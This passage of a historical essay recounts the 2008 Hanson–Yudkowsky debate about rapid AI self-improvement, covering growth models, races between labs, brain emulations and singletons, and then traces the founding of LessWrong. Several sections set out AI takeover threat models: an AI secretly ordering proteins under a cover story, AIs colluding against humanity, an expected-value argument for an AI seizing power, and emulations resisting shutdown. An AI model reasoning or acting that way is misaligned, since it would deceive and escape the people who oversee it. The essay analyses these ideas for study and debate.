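Multiplying both sides by *e*^(−*y*) and integrating from *y* = 0 at *t* = 0 gives 1 − *e*^(−*y*) = *t*, or

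*y* = −ln(1 − *t*).

As *t* approaches 1, *y* grows without limit. With a doubling time of 18 months, one unit of time is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. The engineers run at twice their original speed after 13 months, ten times after about 23, and a hundred times eight days before *t* reaches 1.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody can do infinite computation in 26 months, and added that chip progress might stall for a decade. The emulated engineers would experience all ten years, but if they were running 256 times as fast as people by then, only two weeks would pass for everyone else. He also said that none of this was going to happen. He meant the scenario to illustrate strong feedback, and thought it left out the more interesting possibility of smarter minds.

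Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and said it left out things that even the simplest growth models include. He also compared Yudkowsky's forecast to the pitch of a dot-com entrepreneur who studies many models of demand, finds that sales either fizzle or explode in nearly all of them, and asks for money based on the ones where sales explode. Hanson thought investors would be right to refuse, because very few million-dollar investments return billions. Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google show that no general law forbids such growth, and that he expected most AIs to go nowhere.

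The comparison with business plans was aimed at Yudkowsky's claim that a self-improving AI should either flatline or explode. He argued that a moderate pace would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole." The equations alone don't make the keyhole narrow, because growth can continue while the doublings get further apart, as in his equation from 1998. In d*y*/d*t* = *y*^*a*, this happens for any *a* between 0 and 1. With *a* = ½ and *y* starting at 1, the solution is *y* = (1 + *t*/2)², which neither flatlines nor explodes. It reaches 2 at about *t* = 0.8, 4 at 2.0 and 8 at 3.7.

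Yudkowsky's argument about the time scale is stronger. One unit of *t* in that last equation could be an hour or a century, and there is no particular reason for it to match a human time scale. A mind much faster than ours could get through even a slowing series of improvements in an afternoon, provided it didn't have to wait for anyone or anything outside the computer.

### The work that stays slow

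That proviso matters a great deal. Suppose an AI speeds up a share *s* of the work in some field of research by a factor *f*, and the rest goes on at its old speed. Work that used to take one year now takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*f* years, so research as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*f*).

However large *f* gets, this can't exceed 1/(1 − *s*). Computer engineers know the rule as Amdahl's law.

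| Share of the work that speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 100 |

The first row is Engelbart's problem. If inventors spend 2 percent of their work struggling with typewriters, even the best word processor will make them only about 2 percent faster, and they will get that gain only once. Any tool that helps with a fixed share of the work has a similar limit, so a loop in which such tools help build better ones will not run away.

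An AI is harder to rule out, because the share may not stay fixed. Suppose it handles 90 percent of AI research and then learns to do nine-tenths of what is left. The ceiling on the speedup rises from 10 to 100, and if the AI can do everything, there is no ceiling. The last few percent therefore matter a great deal. Some of that work may be more thinking, which a better AI could take over, but some may be building factories or waiting for experiments to finish, which is harder to speed up. In his Intel example, Yudkowsky gave the emulated engineers fast robots and sensors, and said that if these were the limiting resource, their rate of progress should replace that of the chips in the equation. He didn't estimate how long any of this would delay a real AI.

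### Theories that nobody had tested

Hanson thought Yudkowsky was relying on too many ideas of his own. In "Test Near, Apply Far," posted on December 3, he argued that the distant future is "just the wrong place to try new things." New concepts are far too easy to invent, he wrote, so people should try them first on familiar things where there is plenty of data. For example, if astronomers want to explain the vast empty regions of the distant universe with a new kind of matter, they should ask where they could find or make some nearby.

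Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have forecast the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas tested before there were humans. Hanson admitted that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. This matters because Yudkowsky thought the arrival of AI would be a similar event. But the admission doesn't make an untested theory more reliable, and it may only mean that nobody can forecast such events very well.

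In "Underconstrained Abstractions," a day later, Yudkowsky said that he tested his ideas on the past where he could, but that this often wasn't enough, because several theories can fit the same history. Moore's law could depend on calendar time, rising investment, or how much thinking engineers had done. The calendar-time and thinking theories make different predictions only if engineers start to think faster, which hadn't happened by 2008, so the historical record couldn't be used to choose between them.

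He applied this to economics too. He had earlier supposed that economists leave the origin of discoveries to others, but withdrew the remark when Hanson and another reader told him about endogenous growth theory, an attempt to explain where productivity gains come from. After reading some of it, he was unimpressed by models in which people get new ideas by combining old ones. Combining 100 ideas three at a time gives 161,700 combinations, far more than anyone can explore. He objected that such a model therefore uses only the assumption that ideas outnumber the people available to work on them, and that any other theory with that feature would fit the data equally well.

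Hanson again pointed to the decades of testing behind economists' models and complained that Yudkowsky was asking people to trust theories that only he had examined. Yudkowsky then asked which tested theory could predict how Moore's law would have gone if computers had been able to run human-level researchers from 1970 on. Hanson offered his own paper "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence," which he called early and crude. Yudkowsky read it on the spot and objected that its machine workers grew cheaper over time but never faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add to a standard model before it, too, became untested.

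Hanson explained that economists usually start with a single quantity of labor, which covers the number of workers, their hours and how fast they think. Yudkowsky said that speed and numbers aren't interchangeable, because nine women can't have a baby in one month. A research group given computers a hundred times as fast could run a hundred times as many researchers or run the same ones a hundred times as fast. It would choose whichever mix worked best, so it would gain at least as much as from speed alone. Hanson agreed that it would be reasonable to build a model in which workers' speed had its own effect on research labor, but neither he nor Yudkowsky built one during the debate.

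## Late 2008 and whether one project would outrun the world

Even if AIs could improve themselves very quickly, many of them might do it together. On November 18, 2008, Hanson gave less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky's estimate seemed to him to be above 10 percent, and he called this their largest disagreement. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that some people should be working on making it friendly.

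### What lets one competitor pull away

Two days earlier, in "Friendliness Factors," Hanson had listed the conditions that determine how far a winner gets ahead. He asked readers to imagine several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or cell phone. If the best firm is likely to win by a wide margin, the competitors should worry that this round will be their last.

To illustrate his list, suppose two laboratories, Alder and Birch, are racing to build an AI, and Alder has ten times as much computing power. Alder's advantage grows if winning one round brings in money for the next, and grows further if the first to arrive can easily seize and defend something valuable. If a good AI depends on a few crucial design choices, Alder may get them right and Birch may get them wrong, whereas their luck will tend to even out over thousands of small choices. Their results also diverge more when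 they work for a long time before anyone compares their systems. Customers can widen the gap by insisting on the best system, or on the one that everyone else uses.

Other conditions help Birch. It may make Alder's chips and get more orders when Alder succeeds. Its engineers can copy whatever they hear about Alder's work, especially if both laboratories use the same standards and no law stops them from sharing. If Birch owns part of Alder, it may mind losing less. Antitrust regulators may rein in a winner, or Birch may survive by serving hospitals while Alder serves banks. If twenty more laboratories joined the race, Alder would probably have a closer rival, though Alder would be further ahead of the average laboratory.

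Yudkowsky first complained about the word "friendliness," which he used for an AI's final goals, not its power. After Hanson reworded a sentence, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and suggested more, many of which Hanson added. He pointed out that laboratories with different designs will vary more in quality, and will share less if their values differ or if each hopes to be first to "the Holy Grail." He also mentioned agreements to divide the winnings, and the chance that a successful AI would split into copies that diverge. He focused mostly on what he called *recursivity*, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought it explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term.

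The list has no weights, so it can't be used to calculate a gap. The gap also depends heavily on the growth rate. Suppose Alder and Birch both double their AI's ability at the same steady pace, with Birch some time behind.

| Time to double | Alder's advantage if it leads by three months | Alder's advantage if it leads by two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.2 times | 1.03 times |
| One month | 8 times | 1.4 times |
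| One week | about 8,000 times | 4 times |

Birch can easily live with a three-month delay if ability doubles once a year, but if it doubles every week, Birch may have to copy Alder's work within days to survive. This is why Hanson found Yudkowsky's speeds the hardest part to believe. In his November 30 post, "Stuck In Throat," he wrote that the important consequences all came from a takeoff being much shorter than the usual lead one team has over another, or than the time the others take to react.

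### What there is to copy

Leaks from one AI project help a rival only if the rival can use them, which depends on what makes an AI intelligent. On December 1 Hanson defended Lenat's database of common sense in a post called "I Heart Cyc." Lenat had concluded from his work on Eurisko that researchers overrated architecture, the general design of a mind. He thought AIs learned slowly because they knew so little, so people had to enter knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself.

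Hanson found this reasonable. He added that anyone who, like Yudkowsky, considered Eurisko the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built should take seriously what Lenat, its builder, had learned from it. If Lenat was right, a brilliant new design wouldn't get far on its own, and serious projects would want to import the knowledge others had collected. After many years, Cyc still seemed to contain only a small fraction of common sense, so Hanson didn't expect human-level AI soon.

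Yudkowsky replied, "You heart *what*?" He suggested replacing all the English names in an AI with random strings to see what it could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play just as well. Cyc might still understand "four" and check some simple logic, but he thought the rest of its knowledge was fake. Hanson objected that a person whose every word was replaced this way couldn't hold a conversation either. That is true, but the person could still find the kitchen, and Cyc had no comparable ability.

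Yudkowsky then observed that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, though a chimpanzee's mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that computers already do many things chimpanzees can't. He thought researchers should start with the weak ability most likely to lead to stronger ones, but that nobody yet knew which one that was.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions, Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is mostly about architecture and architecture is mostly about deep insights. His example was the Bayes net, a way to represent which things influence which others. A net might record that both rain and a sprinkler can wet the grass. If the grass is wet, rain is more likely, but it becomes less likely once you learn that the sprinkler was on. Knowing to look for causes this way helps with many subjects. Yudkowsky admitted that he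 hadn't yet said much on the blog to support his claim about architecture. This was a serious gap, because one team could get far ahead through a few deep insights but probably not through a large stock of ordinary knowledge.

### Whether AIs could trade what they know

Yudkowsky made his main case against sharing on December 3, in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality." He described the future he thought Hanson expected, but warned that he might have Hanson's view wrong. In this future, many AIs, each at least as good as a person in its own specialty, trade knowledge and skills with one another. The whole economy takes off together, and people and existing companies share in the benefits.

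Yudkowsky doubted that such specialists could exist. A person doing biology research uses many parts of the mind, and he thought an AI that could do it the way people do could also learn other jobs. He compared a specialist AI to a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

He also thought that AIs would find it difficult to trade thoughts or improvements to their code. Suppose two AIs with identical code each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds more thoughts on it, so their thoughts are soon in different languages. They can start a common language by noticing that they both saw the same apple, but AIs with different designs would find even this hard. Yudkowsky noted that programmers in 2008 could get a database of chess games for a new program, but not a set of finished thoughts about chess, and that it was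 easier to let the program learn from the games itself. Improvements to code would also be hard to move from one design to another. An AI that understood another's improvements well enough to adapt them would already be able to do AI research, and he expected the fast part of the takeoff to begin at about that point.

This is a fair description of AI in 2008, when few programs contained knowledge worth translating. If that knowledge became worth billions, the programs' makers would have a strong reason to adopt common standards, which were already on Hanson's list. Birch also wouldn't need to translate anything if it stole a complete copy of Alder's AI. The argument is strongest where the designs differ, the code is secret and the takeoff is too short for anyone to build an interface.

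Hanson had asked in November what would stop innovations from spreading. He attributed humans' huge lead over chimpanzees to the species barrier, because a useful gene in one species can't easily get into another. He had argued in June that copying keeps such leads much smaller between people.

Yudkowsky replied that the barrier between AIs and people would be even worse, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a biological brain or speed up its neurons. Even if the AIs shared everything with each other, he wrote, people would be like a country that can't adopt new technology or receive investment. He thought a group of AIs might make a deal among themselves and take over without caring about humanity. This is a strong reply because it doesn't require any one AI to get ahead of the others. But the danger then depends less on who wins a race than on whether people can still own things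 afterward.

### Doing without suppliers

To outrun the rest of the world, a project would have to manage without its help. In "Dreams of Autarky," first written in 1999 and excerpted on the blog on November 27, Hanson argued that futurists expect far too much self-sufficiency. They imagine space colonies that make everything they need, though a colony in Antarctica would be easier and hardly anyone wants to build one. They also imagine small groups advancing their technology without outside help. Hanson suspected that such people were picturing the small tribes in which humans evolved. In his view, they didn't appreciate how much of their wealth came from trade.

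Yudkowsky's example that day was molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machinery that builds things atom by atom. In "Total Nano Domination," he guessed that someone who received a modern computer in 1950 couldn't use it to take over the world, because making more would require chip factories. A nanofactory that came with designs for power plants and weapons would be more dangerous, since it could also make more nanofactories. He argued that races between competitors become less stable as they bring more of their supply chains in-house.

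He then added brain emulations that do research at ten thousand times human speed, so they get about a year of thinking done in 50 minutes. If one country makes its emulations 50 percent faster and its rival takes 50 minutes to catch up, the leader gains an extra half year of research. It may use that time to find the next improvement, and its lead can compound.

Yudkowsky conceded that factories would probably be able to make 25 percent of their own parts before they could make 90 percent, so several countries might advance together and nobody would gain a sudden advantage. He didn't think this scenario would happen, because he expected someone to build an unfriendly AI first.

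Hanson denied that better technology always makes production more local. In "Whither Manufacturing?," he recalled that many people in the 1970s had expected everyone to share a few huge computers, because computing was cheaper on big machines. They had forgotten how much trouble shared machines are to administer. Manufacturing involves similar tradeoffs. A bulk-materials plant's output rises with its volume, but its cost rises roughly with its surface area. A plant with eight times the volume therefore costs only about four times as much (8^(2/3) = 4). That halves the cost per unit, though shipping costs can cancel out the saving.

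Hanson added that an AI would find it harder to secretly build the equipment for a takeover if production stayed spread out. Yudkowsky answered that a smart AI could order proteins by mail and invent a cover story. Hanson was struck by how much intelligence this assumed. A week-old machine whose only act in the outside world had been to order a few proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than everyone else's.

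### A race to copy the brain

Hanson preferred to argue about emulations, the kind of machine intelligence he understood best. In "Emulations Go Foom," posted on November 22, he imagined how investors would behave. Exclusive rights to an emulation that cost less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. A 1 percent chance at a $10 trillion prize would be worth $100 billion on average. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try once such a chance cost less than $1 billion, and most of them to fail within a decade. He couldn't think of many ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the winner would be much more than a year ahead.

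The winner would then try to make its emulation cheaper, mostly through many small improvements. It would start selling when an emulated worker cost much less than a human one. Selling would risk leaks, but the revenue would be hard to resist. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept the product, giving competitors time to catch up. The leader might make trillions, and its country might dominate the world as Britain once had, but Hanson didn't expect it to rule everyone.

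The effect on wages follows from his 1994 article. Suppose an emulated accountant costs $10 an hour to run and a human accountant earns $50. The first owner of such an emulation can charge $45 and keep $35. Once other owners can copy accountants too, they will undercut each other until the price is close to $10. The emulation then earns just enough to pay for its hardware, and no human can make a living as an accountant. People who own capital may still become very rich.

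Carl Shulman, who wrote two guest posts for the debate, thought the leader would have better things to do than sell accountants. His post "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" uses three quantities: *s*, the years of research already spent on improving emulations; *h*, the project's hardware; and *e*, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The stock of research then grows at the rate

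d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*,

where *e* depends on *s*, because past research makes emulations more efficient. Shulman claimed that steady doubling would need a different relation between *e* and *s* for each amount of hardware. That is true only for doubling at a fixed pace. If *e* is proportional to *s*, research doubles steadily with any amount of hardware, and ten times the hardware makes it double ten times as fast.

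His main point still holds after the correction. A project that has reached this stage with a thousand human researchers might suddenly be able to run a million emulated ones. If progress rose in proportion, a year's work would take about nine hours. If it rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, because they got in each other's way, a year's work would take 11 or 12 days. Either speed would matter in a race where the leader is months ahead.

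The project would still need the hardware. Shulman expected a government to seize any company that had this technology and give it the nation's computers. A company that stayed hidden could sell music, games and books without saying who made them, or promise a few dozen billionaires "the Moon."

Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion." If an emulated researcher costs $10 an hour to run but rents for $50, an owner who uses it for his own research gives up $50 in rent, so he pays as much as his rivals do. Yudkowsky replied that the leader was getting its researchers wholesale. Hanson was right about a company that rents out its emulations, but the company in Shulman's scenario keeps them to itself, so its rivals can't hire them.

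The economist James Miller supported Hanson on one point, arguing that a rival that expects to make money eventually can borrow all it needs today, so the leader's income isn't a special advantage. Shulman answered that lenders would need to trust courts to enforce the debt, and that a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might soon be too powerful for any court.

In his own guest post, "Billion Dollar Bots," Miller suggested that people would see emulations coming years in advance. A group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of computers off-peak for a thousand hours, enough to run one slow emulation and prove that it worked. Everyone would then expect cheaper hardware to transform the economy, and governments would spend trillions trying to get there first. The United States and China might both prefer to go slowly and make sure the emulations were friendly,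 but each would be better off racing, whatever the other did. Miller hoped the United States would be so far ahead that China wouldn't try.

In his other post, Shulman asked what would happen to the workers. Suppose a company runs millions of copies of Alice, a programmer trained in one computer language. When a new language comes in, copies of Bob do the work for less, and the Alices can no longer pay for their hardware. Shulman doubted that they would quietly let the company switch them off. They might seize property, with help from others who expected to be next. If the owners had enough control over them to prevent this, somebody could use the same control to take over the world.

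Hanson replied on November 24 with "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap." He argued that people in many poor societies had accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the unproductive old, and that most of these societies weren't totalitarian. He said owners could offer the Alices retirement at a slow, cheap speed, fit their bodies with disabling devices, or put other copies of Alice in charge of switching them off. Shulman agreed that such methods could work, but thought they supported his claim about control. He asked how likely a secret government project with a six-month lead was to take over the world by these means. Hanson replied, without giving a number, that the power to repossess a body, as lenders now repossess cars, was nowhere near enough to create a totalitarian world.

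### War, trade and who should rule

By then the argument in the comments had become heated. In the e-book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson compares Shulman's comments to "crazy paranoid rants" and asks whether any social scientist finds them remotely plausible. Miller answers yes and imagines ten people on an island with limited food, where each could live longer by killing the others.

In "Total Tech Wars" on November 29, Hanson warned against careless talk of a war over technology. He argued that every new technology has winners and losers, so people can describe any new technology as a battle in a war to the finish. Once a large enough group believes in such a war, it exists, because the others have to defend themselves. Hanson also mentioned the many wasteful programs that governments have justified by saying their region had to win some technological race.

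Yudkowsky, who preferred the term "winner-take-all," argued that beliefs affect the outcome only in some cases. If progress is smooth enough, nobody can take over even when everyone keeps secrets. If it is somewhat steep, a leader can pull away when people keep secrets but not when they share. If it has cliffs, someone will get the chance to take over whatever people believe. He thought nanotechnology was probably the middle case and AI was the last. This is a good answer to Hanson's worry about self-fulfilling prophecies, but it doesn't show that AI progress has a cliff.

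Hanson and Yudkowsky each thought the burden of proof lay with the other. Hanson had learned from growth economists that innovations usually spread, so he wanted "a damn good additional argument" that a technology would let one group keep so much more to itself than any group before it. Yudkowsky had learned from evolution that a small change in brains could leave the other apes far behind. He had also been to AI conferences where no two designs seemed able to share anything. He considered a single winner the natural outcome and wrote that "Getting out of it would imply special difficulty, not getting into it." Hanson noticed that readers attacked his social science but never said he had misused Yudkowsky's ideas about optimization. Yudkowsky was shocked that Hanson thought ordinary growth economics could cover improvements to the brain itself.

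They also disagreed about whether trade would protect people from an AI with alien goals. The case for trade relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from exchange even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in the same time an AI can make either one computer chip or one report, and a person will write the report for half a chip. The AI does better by making the chip and buying the report. But the person also uses land and energy. If the AI could make ten more chips with those, it would gain much more by taking them, unless the person or the law could stop it.

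Hanson claimed that self-interest would restrain the powerful. Shulman objected that self-interest stops protecting people when their work is worth less than the cost of keeping them alive. Hanson thought this was true only if one assumed a war. He wrote that most conflicts in modern societies take place within a system of property, and that the winners seldom do the losers much harm. He found it strange to assume that the many poor would immediately exterminate the few rich. Shulman pointed to twentieth-century genocides against prosperous minorities.

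In Yudkowsky's simplified example, an unfriendly AI that alone has nanotechnology can either trade, which is worth 10 units to it, or take over the universe, which is worth 1,000. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, the AI should try whenever its chance of success is above 1 percent, so law would have to be almost perfect to deter it. But the numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the AI already has a decisive lead, which Hanson doubted. Hanson agreed that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight, but complained that Yudkowsky hadn't defined "unfriendly."

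In "Singletons Rule OK," published on November 30, Yudkowsky defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give somebody the option of becoming a singleton. An AI that sought only to make paper clips would use that option to take everything, including the atoms in people's bodies, but a friendly AI might leave everyone alone. He also mentioned gentler routes to a singleton, such as emulated people who run their world under a constitution and decide by majority vote.

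He thought a future without any global rules would be terrible. Its inhabitants would waste most of the universe's resources racing to grab them, a danger Hanson himself had written about. Nobody could stop a sadist with a powerful enough computer from torturing vast numbers of simulated people. Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose the kind, but he was wary of the war it might take to create one.

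Yudkowsky asked what Hanson would do if he came to believe that one AI could leap ahead. Hanson said that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight. Yudkowsky found this too bleak and wanted him to look for ways to avoid the war. Hanson then said that under Yudkowsky's assumptions he might well join his coalition, but he still thought a plan to build an AI that would take over the world sounded like a declaration of war on everyone else. Yudkowsky objected that in a total war somebody should at least get stabbed, and he was writing a computer program.

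Hanson replied that a person who steps on an ant may not be trying very hard, though to the ant it could seem like total war. But if the person announces his intention and has badly underestimated the ant, he may get hurt. Hanson thought the same could happen to AI projects that said they meant to take over the world. If new AIs couldn't take over easily, the announcement alone might start a serious conflict.

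## How the debate ended and the blog divided, 2008–2009

Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote their closing statements in the second week of December 2008, and neither had persuaded the other. Hanson went first with "Wrapping Up," noting that the discussion had already taken more time than he had planned.

He argued that strangers cooperate on a very large scale because fighting destroys the things they would fight over, and because property law lets them make binding deals. He wanted to treat an AI developer like the owner of a pit bull, who may keep the dog if he can pay for any harm it does to the neighbors. Developers would carry insurance, and nervous insurers would insist on tests and slow development where necessary. He understood Yudkowsky to fear that developers, insurers, regulators and judges would all badly underestimate a new AI, which could go from unnoticed to unstoppable in a few weeks.

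Insurance is a reasonable remedy for an AI that ruins a company or a city, but it's useless against one that takes over the world, because nobody would be left to collect. Since the proposal depends on Hanson being right about takeoff, it couldn't reassure anyone who thought he was wrong.

### Sixty doublings

Readers kept asking Hanson to return to the core argument. In "What Core Argument?" he replied that he couldn't find much of one. As he understood it, Yudkowsky thought a single AI might grow within about a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. Hanson guessed that this meant more than 20 orders of magnitude of growth, or roughly 60 doublings. He said that hardly any AI researchers or growth economists would expect this, and that the usual historical comparisons gave no reason to expect it either.

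Yudkowsky answered with "What I Think, If Not Why," a list of his positions that he disliked writing because it left out his reasons. He said his argument didn't require a takeoff as short as a week and would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. He measured time in the steps of a two-gigahertz processor, which performs about 10¹⁵ in a week, 10¹⁷ in two years and nearly 10¹⁹ in a century. He considered this a narrow range, and he thought a takeoff would probably look fast to people if it happened at all.

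That was a bigger concession than it may have seemed. Sixty doublings in a week is one every 2.8 hours, while sixty in two years is one every 12 days. In his paper on growth, Hanson had projected that the world economy might soon double every 9 to 16 days. The comparison is rough, because an AI's ability and the world's output are different quantities. Still, with a two-year takeoff the two sides were no longer far apart on speed, and their remaining disagreement was over whether one project would keep the gains.

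Two years would also give other people time to act. A commenter on *What I Think, If Not Why* pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, people might have another year to destroy it. The discussion then turned to whether they would want to, since by then the AI might be the best search engine available.

In November Hanson had put the chance of a sudden, local takeoff by a hand-coded AI below 1 percent and guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was above 10 percent. Their closing posts didn't narrow the gap. The two men did agree about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Both had signed up for it, and Hanson followed the debate with a post called "We Agree: Get Froze."

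### Why they thought they still disagreed

In "True Sources of Disagreement," Yudkowsky tried to explain why he and Hanson had failed to agree. He thought each of them had to work out the reasons for his own beliefs, because neither could observe the other's thinking. Yudkowsky had worn himself out on a walk trying to work out why he expected AI to depend on a few large insights.

Yudkowsky's best guess was that Hanson's models contained too many black boxes. Hanson assumed that machine workers would be much like people, only cheaper and more numerous, and asked how the economy would change. Yudkowsky wanted to open one box and ask what would happen if the mind inside were faster or better designed. He admitted that he seldom thought about more than one box at a time.

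Hanson drew the contrast differently in "Two Visions of Heritage." He thought most of what people inherit is content, the enormous number of useful details stored in bodies, minds and economies. In his account of Yudkowsky's vision, a small team of geniuses discovers the right architecture for a mind, and the resulting AI reinvents everything else and forever loves what the team told it to love. Yudkowsky objected strongly to the last part. He had written many posts against programmers giving an AI their own values, and wanted the AI to work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

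The two accounts are fairly compatible. An economist who studies many similar agents will notice trade and copying, while a designer who studies one agent will notice its design. But this doesn't show that either was wrong about AI, and neither could use the diagnosis to correct his forecast.

In "The Mechanics of Disagreement," Yudkowsky asked how two people who knew Aumann's theorem could go on disagreeing. He used a fair coin that has landed out of sight. Ann has evidence favoring heads by 4 to 1, so she tells Bob that the chance of heads is 80 percent. Bob, who has independent evidence, replies that he now puts it at 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3. (The names are added here.)

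If Bob took Ann's evidence at full value, she can work out what he must have seen:

(4 : 1) × (1 : 12) = 4 : 12 = 1 : 3.

His own evidence favors tails by 12 to 1, and Ann should accept his answer. But suppose Bob thinks Ann overrates her arguments, and counts them as only 2 to 1. Then his own evidence favors tails by just 6 to 1, because (2 : 1) × (1 : 6) is also 1 : 3. If Ann still trusts her 4 to 1, she gets

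(4 : 1) × (1 : 6) = 4 : 6,

which is a 40 percent chance of heads. They stay apart at 25 and 40 percent, though both can multiply.

Ann has presumably already discounted her arguments to allow for her own possible mistakes, so Bob's reply implies that he thinks she should have discounted them more. Yudkowsky insisted that she should move toward Bob only if it makes her own beliefs more accurate, not as a courtesy in the hope that he will move toward her.

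This is a good description of how the argument with Hanson got stuck, but it leads back to the question he had asked in 2006. Ann needs some reason to think she is a better judge of her own reliability than Bob is, and most people believe this about themselves whether or not it's true.

Hanson's explanation was simpler. He thought Yudkowsky was relying on new ideas that nobody else had tested, and he gave weight to the many specialists who would reject the conclusion. He had treated disagreement with David Lewis in a similar way. The appeal to specialists is awkward for Hanson, because most growth economists would also have rejected the idea of an economy that doubles every couple of weeks.

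### A question about workload

The organizers were discussing the blog's future before most of this took place. Yudkowsky's post on the subject, *Whither OB*, is dated November 17, 2008, on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong's archive. That was five days after Hanson's story about UberTool. Yudkowsky announced that Hanson planned to cut back once the two had held their "long-awaited Disagreement about AI self-improvement." He said he was "way over schedule" and would stop posting every day.

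He saw three possibilities. They could find seven good authors to write one post a week each, open the site to readers' posts, or close it and keep the archive online. Bostrom didn't want to keep it going if that meant a slow decline. Yudkowsky thought it was too early to give up on a blog that got more than a quarter of a million page views a month. He also pointed out that its most popular post was by a reader, Kai Chang, about a professor who put one false statement into every lecture. He proposed keeping Overcoming Bias with fewer posts and starting a community site beside it. Both FHI and the Singularity Institute had offered to pay for software.

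Many readers were relieved because they couldn't keep up with the daily posts, and several said one good essay a week would be enough. One reader called the blog the "Robin and Eliezer show" with occasional guest hosts and doubted it would be worth much without those two.

The plan for a community site got a more mixed response. Readers who knew Digg and Reddit, where users vote on what others see, warned of mob rule and groupthink. Some proposed rules to prevent this, such as charging a small fee to join or requiring either real names or complete anonymity. One wanted a "benign dictator" to choose the best posts for the blog. Another reader complained that people of lower rank had nowhere to ask what a prior was, because questions got lost in long comment threads.

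Someone registered the domain lesswrong.com on December 10, in the same week as the closing statements. On January 27, 2009, Yudkowsky announced a site built from Reddit's source code. Readers would vote on every post, and the chief editors would promote the best ones to Overcoming Bias, which would remain the front page. If readers didn't send in good posts, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom might separate the two sites again. Yudkowsky told one persistent critic that he looked forward to voting the critic's comments down instead of deleting them.

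Yudkowsky then reported, in a February 26 note quoted by Timelines Wiki, that he, Hanson and Bostrom had changed their plan for how the two sites would relate. By early March the sites were separate, and each listed the other's five latest posts in its sidebar. A reader commenting on *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong* (2009) wondered why everything couldn't go on the new site.

These steps explain why the launch date varies by source. LessWrong gives February 2009, which fits the test version that opened for registration and comments on February 26. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, gives early March, when ordinary users could begin to post. Timelines Wiki dates this change to March 5. Some reference works give February 1, but none of the announcements mentions any event that day, and the date may stand for the whole month.

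The blog probably did not split because Hanson and Yudkowsky had fallen out over AI. Hanson already intended to cut back before their main argument, and Yudkowsky's reasons were his schedule and his wish for a community that could produce its own posts. They may have had a quarrel they did not announce, but Hanson became an administrator of LessWrong and wrote two of its earliest posts, on March 1 and 3, which he is unlikely to have done after a serious break.

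### Two months without the singularity

In *And Say No More Of It*, posted on February 9, 2009, Yudkowsky announced that the singularity would be off limits on LessWrong for a while. Overcoming Bias had spent months on the subject, and he wanted the new site to start as a site about rationality.

According to LessWrong's *Topic That Must Not Be Named*, the ban covered the singularity and artificial general intelligence and lasted until the end of April. The test version had opened about nine weeks earlier. Users joked about the forbidden topics and called Yudkowsky's employer "The Institute that Must Not be Named."

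Yudkowsky was open about having another purpose. He had spent years trying to start a singularity movement directly, and "it just wasn't getting traction." He hoped that people who learned to reason better would be more likely to see why AI mattered. But he thought that anyone who teaches a subject to serve another goal must still teach it properly and for its own sake, or the teaching will suffer.

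The ban was a sensible precaution. If the new site's first users had come to talk about superintelligence, everyone else might have left before the site's habits were settled. But the ban couldn't make the audience neutral, because the site began with Yudkowsky's old posts and some of its first users came from SL4, his mailing list on superintelligent AI.

### Where the writers went

Yudkowsky and Hanson had both meant to write less. Instead, Yudkowsky began LessWrong with a long series about building communities of rationalists, and Hanson ended up having to fill Overcoming Bias by himself.

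According to the Overcoming Bias *About* page, Hanson ran it as a wide-ranging personal blog for three years. In 2012 he wanted time to write a book, so Katja Grace, Rob Wiblin and Carl Shulman joined him. Shulman had argued with him about emulations as a guest in 2008, so for a while the blog again published one of Hanson's best critics. In 2013 Hanson decided that he had changed his work habits, and he went back to running the blog alone. He later moved it to Substack, a newsletter service.

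Finney also wrote for LessWrong. In October 2009 he announced there that he had ALS, which gradually paralyzes the body, and that he hoped to keep programming and writing with the help of a computer. He died in August 2014, and the cryonics company Alcor froze his body.

The Oxford contributors had other places to publish. Roache, Shackel and Sandberg wrote for *Practical Ethics*, a blog run from the university, and Sandberg also had his own blog. Armstrong became a frequent author on LessWrong. In December 2011, the personal blog post *Futurists blogging about thinking* described LessWrong as associated with both FHI and the Singularity Institute, and quoted the site's statement that Overcoming Bias was still its "sister site."

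LessWrong soon had a similar problem with its writers. The site was busiest from 2011 to 2013, but around 2013 many of its best-known authors left for personal blogs, where, according to LessWrong's own history, they could write without asking whether a subject was within bounds. Scott Alexander, one of the most popular, started *Slate Star Codex* in February 2013. Activity on LessWrong reached its lowest point in 2016 and 2017, and a rebuilt version opened for public testing in September 2017.

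### The end of the Oxford institute

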